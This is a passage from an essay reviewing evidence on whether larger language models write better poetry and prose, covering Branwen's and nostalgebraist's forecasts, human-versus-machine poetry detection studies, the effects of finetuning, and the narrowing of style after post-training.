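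Prompting made comparisons even harder, because when a person tries many prompts and keeps the best result, it reflects the person's skill as well as the model's. He asked what the smallest version of GPT-2 might have done with the same attention, though he conceded that it was probably "not much". He also distrusted impressions of quality, including his own. He could barely notice a difference when he moved his bot from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and thought even that might be confirmation bias. The bot seemed a little smarter only after several such steps.

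This is a serious objection to the scaling hypothesis, which requires larger models to become qualitatively more capable. It weakens the forecast about poetry much less, because a reader who wants a good poem can throw the bad ones away and hardly cares whether they are dull or nonsensical. Such a reader would notice a lower failure rate.

A writer known as janus, whose experiments nostalgebraist had praised, replied that small gains in reliability can add up to abrupt gains in ability. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one fatal error ruins it. A model that avoids fatal errors at 90% of tokens completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts:

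0.9^100 ≈ 0.000027

At 99% it succeeds more than a third of the time, and at 99.9% about nine times in ten.

The same calculation also works in reverse, from Branwen's ratios to error rates. If a poem has 100 tokens, one success in 300 corresponds to a fatal error at about 5.5% of tokens, one in 75 to 4.2%, and one in 5 to 1.6%. The number of poems someone must read to find a good one falls sixtyfold, while the error rate falls only by a factor of about three and a half. Branwen, judging whole poems, could therefore see a leap where nostalgebraist saw steady, unremarkable progress. Nostalgebraist replied to janus that an odd word usually weakens a text without ruining it, so quality ought to rise more smoothly than the calculation implies. He is probably right about poems, which can absorb many odd words.

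Branwen had replied somewhat heatedly in the comments on the 2020 post. He compared its author to "Reviewer #3", the proverbially unreasonable academic referee, and insisted that the paper was important for its scaling curves and for meta-learning. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Gwern 2022), two years after GPT-3's release, he recalled "A Disappointing Paper" as the consensus of its day and wrote that "the curves have not bent". Neither reply addresses the later objection to his ratios.

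### How the sceptic's forecasts fared

Some of nostalgebraist's positions did not last long. He had expected people always to prefer finetuning to prompting as a practical tool, but later admitted that the release of OpenAI's API had "blindsided" him. He had also written that scaling almost never produces a sudden jump in ability. When he published the 2021 essay, four months after drafting it, he added a note about early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Two of the four example tasks improved smoothly with size, but the other two jumped at around 100 billion parameters. He still held that calling GPT-3's use of examples "meta-learning" had confused people, since the examples may only indicate which of the model's existing skills to use.

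His boldest forecast was that larger models would sound more and more like abstract reasoners and that "little will come of it". This was wrong. By May 2022 Branwen could point to systems that solved programming-contest problems and even a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and later models have gone far beyond that. But their makers changed the training as well as the size, so the forecast's failure may not be due to scale alone.

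He also predicted that in GPT-4's stories Dumbledore would still die and come back to life, only a little less often. This is nearly impossible to disprove because he gave no rate or length of text, so a single story with this mistake would be enough to confirm it.

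## What have later models shown about size and good writing?

Most readers can no longer tell a language model's poems from human ones, and many like the model's better. Trained writers have been less favorable, at least when a model works only from a prompt. Few experiments have varied a model's size while changing little else, and in those the larger models only sometimes wrote better.

### Telling machine poems from human ones

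The best-known test is already dated because it used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Smithsonian Magazine reported in 2024 that Porter and Machery had 1,634 people read ten poems each. Five were by a famous poet, such as Emily Dickinson or T.S. Eliot, and five were ChatGPT's imitations of that poet. Readers correctly guessed whether the poet or ChatGPT had written a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

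Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, put far more work into the poems. For seven months they ran a Hebrew poetry workshop for GPT-4, in which they explained a principle, had the model draft poems, criticised the drafts and asked for revisions. The model summarised each lesson, and the summaries went into later prompts, but its parameters never changed. It then wrote 30 poems, from which the researchers picked a subset with fewer near-duplicates and a wider range of topics. Fifty humanities students and graduates each judged three of these poems and three by established poets. They called the human poems human in 81 of 150 judgements (54%) and the machine poems human in 78 of 150 (52%). With so few judgements, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 14 points in the machine's favour to 18 in the poets'.

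In the workshop, GPT-4 wrote coherent free verse, but Tohar and colleagues could not teach it to keep up the rhyme and metre of the classical Hebrew forms. They blamed next-word prediction, which they thought was poorly suited to the planning that rhyme requires.

In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) cut 16 Czech poems at a natural break, asked GPT-4.5 for another stanza, and deliberately used whatever it wrote. Each of 126 readers then judged whether a human or an AI had written each stanza in a mixture of these and the poets' own, and 45.8% of their guesses were correct. For contemporary poems, only 40.2% were correct, which is too far below 50% to be chance. Readers therefore noticed some difference between those stanzas but drew the wrong conclusion from it. One likely reason is that a stanza from the middle of a contemporary poem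 makes little sense by itself. On a scale from 0 to 4, readers gave the contemporary poets' stanzas 1.6 for making sense and GPT-4.5's 2.5.

The weakest of these tests is also one of the newest, *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen readers made 240 judgements of machine poems and 80 of human ones. According to the paper's table, they were right about 109 of the 240 and 34 of the 80. The text gives an 83% error rate for human poems, which doesn't fit the table's 57.5%. The readers rated each poem on five criteria, such as clarity and originality, and Biswas and colleagues concede that they should also have asked for an overall verdict. The human poems came from social media, private archives and open websites, so they may have been easier to match than Dickinson's.

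| Study | Model | Readers | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 1,634 | 46.6% |
| Marklová and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 126 | 45.8% |
| Tohar and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4 | 50 | 51% |
| Biswas and colleagues, 2026 | three open models | 16 | 44.7% |

The languages, poems and readers differ too much for a ranking. But readers were already just guessing with GPT-3.5's poems, so this kind of test can't show any later improvement.

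Other judges do better at telling human poems from machine-written ones. Biswas and colleagues had a language model, Gemma 4, classify all 5,970 of their poems, and it got 90% right, compared with the 75% it would have scored by calling every poem machine-written. When it correctly identified a machine poem, the reason it gave most often was a rigid, predictable rhyme scheme. It recognized human poems by their odd grammar and text-message spelling.

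Literature students can also notice a difference when they see poems side by side. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five Korean literature students ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work. Each set contained one human poem, one GPT-5.2 wrote from an ordinary prompt, and one it wrote with guidance on form. First place earned two points and second place one, so random ranking would give each kind of poem about 40 points per student. The human poems averaged 48.8, the guided ones 45.0, and those from ordinary prompts 26.2. The gap between the human and guided poems could easily be chance, but the poems from ordinary prompts scored clearly lower.

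### Do readers prefer them?

Porter and Machery's readers also rated the ChatGPT poems higher on qualities including beauty and rhythm. The computer scientist Ernest Davis responded in November 2024 with an essay called *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. Both could be right, since people who seldom read poetry may well prefer a banal poem to a good one they can't follow.

The Czech readers also preferred the machine's stanzas, giving them an average of 2.0 for liking, compared with 1.4 for the poets'. Ratings differed more by who readers thought had written a stanza, averaging 2.3 for those they took to be human and 1.0 for those they took to be machine-made. Prejudice against machines could explain this gap, but Marklová and colleagues point out that readers may instead have assumed that stanzas they disliked came from a machine. To separate the two explanations, researchers would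 have to assign the labels at random and see whether the same stanza scored lower when readers believed a machine had written it.

Results for prose are similar. More than 86,000 readers took a blind quiz in *The New York Times*, and 54% preferred the machine's passages to the human ones.

### What trained writers think, and what finetuning adds

That quiz figure comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The paper's own experiment is the most informative for judging Branwen and Presser's method because it tests what finetuning adds to a model that is already large, although it uses prose rather than verse.

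Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. They asked the writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to write up to 450 words in the style of a given prize-winning author. The prompt contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and an outline of what should happen. The researchers then finetuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and had it write again. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who had written them, and the writers never judged their own work.

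The published results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the model's excerpt with probability p, the odds of choosing it are p/(1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human's are (1 − p)/p. The ratio divides the first by the second:

OR = (p / (1 − p))²

The striking figure of 8.16 for the finetuned model's style, as judged by trained writers, therefore means that they chose it 74% of the time. Someone who took 8.16 for ordinary odds would get 89%. Converting the other ratios in the same way gives these shares:

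| How often readers chose the model's excerpt | Prompted models | Finetuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, for quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, for style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, for quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, for style | 51% | 80% |

General readers thought the prompted models wrote better than the trained writers did, while the trained writers strongly disagreed. After finetuning, the trained writers also preferred the model's writing, though only narrowly on quality, where the margin of error runs from 52% to 63%. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because the first averages three models and 50 authors and the second covers one model and 30 authors. Still, finetuning does not change a model's size, and no plausible difference between the three models would explain a rise from 27% to 58%.

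In 2020 Branwen wondered whether finetuning would help GPT-3 nearly as much as it had helped GPT-2. Finetuning evidently still brought a large gain for GPT-4o, a later and stronger model, but the reason seems to be different. GPT-2 had been trained on little verse, so finetuning taught it what poems are like. With GPT-4o, which could already imitate a named author, finetuning mainly removed bad habits. An automatic detector identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the finetuned ones. Trained writers were less likely to choose a prompted excerpt if it had a higher detector score, and clichés explained part of this. Imitations were no better for authors with more published text, which also suggests that the model did not lack knowledge. The procedure cost a median of $81 per author, less than Branwen and Presser's bill for November 2019.

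### How post-training narrows a model's style

The bad habits probably come largely from post-training, the stage after next-token training in which developers turn a model into an assistant. Developers often use preference learning at this stage, which Branwen had hoped in 2019 would make poems more surprising. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* (2024), he blames preference learning for chatbots that write little but rhyming quatrains. He calls the problem mode collapse, in which a model's answers narrow to the same few kinds.

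The cause, in his view, is that developers score each answer in isolation and reward average popularity. Suppose that 55% of readers like a rhyming poem about autumn and 50% like an unrhymed one. If a model writes the rhyming poem a fraction q of the time, its average approval is:

0.55q + 0.50(1 − q)

This is highest when q is 1, so the best policy is never to write the unrhymed poem, even if half the readers would enjoy it. In practice, developers also penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which limits the narrowing but doesn't remove the incentive.

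In the Czech experiment, for example, the contemporary poets hardly rhymed, scoring 0.3 for rhyme on the scale from 0 to 4, but GPT-4.5's continuations of the same poems scored 1.1. The model continued one free-verse poem, about two old acquaintances meeting in a jellyfish museum, with rhymes that reminded Marklová and colleagues of clichéd romantic poetry.

Biswas and colleagues found a similar narrowing in vocabulary. With the most common words left out, their human poems contained 13,574 different words in a total of about 105,000, while Llama 3.3's imitations of the same 11 poets contained 5,868 in about 164,000. Unusual spellings such as "u" for "you" inflate the human count, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

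*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measures this more directly, using the same formula as the loss to express how uncertain each next token is. Its paired figures appear to compare each model before and after post-training. On stories from *The New Yorker*, uncertainty fell from 1.14 to 0.76 in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and from 0.99 to 0.74 in the 27-billion version. It also fell in the OLMo and Qwen models but rose slightly in Llama 3.1. Uncertainty was also lower in larger models, but the effect was weaker. Before post-training, the 27-billion version of Gemma was only 0.15 below the 4-billion version.

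Branwen argues that scaling did not cause the problem and that developers could fix it if they cared to. His example is Suno, a music service whose lyrics were monotonous until it switched to a model finetuned for lyrics. Chakrabarty and colleagues' results support him, since finetuning removed many of GPT-4o's mannerisms. But size may contribute somewhat, because *NoveltyBench* (2025) found that larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family.

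To make developers care, Branwen proposes tests that penalise repetition. In one, a model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, expands the new summary, and so on. The score is the number of rounds before the model produces the same story twice, so a model with little range would score low.

### Branwen's own later poems

Branwen has kept writing poems with models, and the *‘GPT poetry’ directory* lists seven from 2022 to 2025. His method has changed completely since 2019, when he generated a million words and looked for the good parts. *Bell, Crow, Moon* (2025) is eleven short variations, in Japanese forms, on a single image of a struck gong, crows leaving the trees and the moon behind them. An elegy from April 2026, which he wrote mainly with Claude, GPT and Kimi models, is patterned partly on Gray's "Elegy", a poem that GPT-2-117M had reproduced almost word for word.

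In a comment on Hollis Robbins's newsletter, Branwen wrote that most of this process could probably be automated, but that he had never got a model to supply a good starting point. Each poem began with an image of his own, which the models helped him develop, so even good poems can't show what the models would write alone. This was also nostalgebraist's complaint about prompting.

### How much does size contribute?

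Isolating the effect of size requires comparing models of the same family, which share a design and much of their training. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for poetry, asking each model for single lines that met an instruction such as using a particular literary device. GPT-4o scored the lines from 0 to 1. Larger models scored about the same as smaller ones in the same family. The OLMo models scored about 0.40 at 1 billion parameters and 0.39 at 7 billion, and the Pythia models scored 0.44 at 6.9 billion and 0.45 at 12 billion. Post-training raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's score to 0.62, almost level with the 0.63 for lines written by people.

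That jump exaggerates how much post-training improves poetry, because the scoring rewarded following instructions, which post-training teaches models to do. The larger models did write more original lines. In OLMo, the share of five-word phrases absent from the training text rose from 32% to 41% with size, and post-training increased it to 71%. This is compatible with the evidence of narrowing, since a model can avoid copying its training text and still repeat itself.

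Two comparisons of larger models disagree about how much size helps. In *CreativityPrism* (2025), the Qwen2.5 models scored 0.207 for creative writing at 7 billion parameters, 0.338 at 32 billion and 0.385 at 72 billion. In *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025), a broader test of creativity, the 32-billion version scored 35.4 and the 72-billion version 35.3. This second result covers only the step from 32 to 72 billion, a little more than a doubling, and *CreativityPrism* also found a smaller gain there than from 7 to 32 billion.

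Branwen's forecast covers a much wider range of sizes than any of these comparisons. Models with 7 and 72 billion parameters differ in size by a factor of about ten, while GPT-2-117M and his imagined GPT-2-enormous differ by a factor of about 10,000. A gain too small to notice within one model family could add up to a large one over that wider range, but no experiment has tested this on poems with everything else held constant.

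Automatic scoring adds further doubt. Padmakumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between GPT-4o's scores for poetry and people's, which is useful but far from perfect. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), human experts rated 150 machine-written poems in the style of the Tang dynasty. They gave Qwen's poems an average of 4.53, compared with 3.76 for Gemma's and 3.72 for DeepSeek's. Model judges had scored the three almost equally, and their scores didn't reflect obvious faults of metre and sound. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) calls for the same caution because it also used a model to judge writing. That model, which was trained for the task, rated GPT-4.5 no higher than its rivals, although GPT-4.5 was reputed to be the best writer among them.

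Extra computation can also improve a model without making it larger. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* compared Qwen models of equal size and found that the ones that reasoned at length before answering did significantly better on every measure of creativity. For these models, longer output seemed to matter more than additional parameters.
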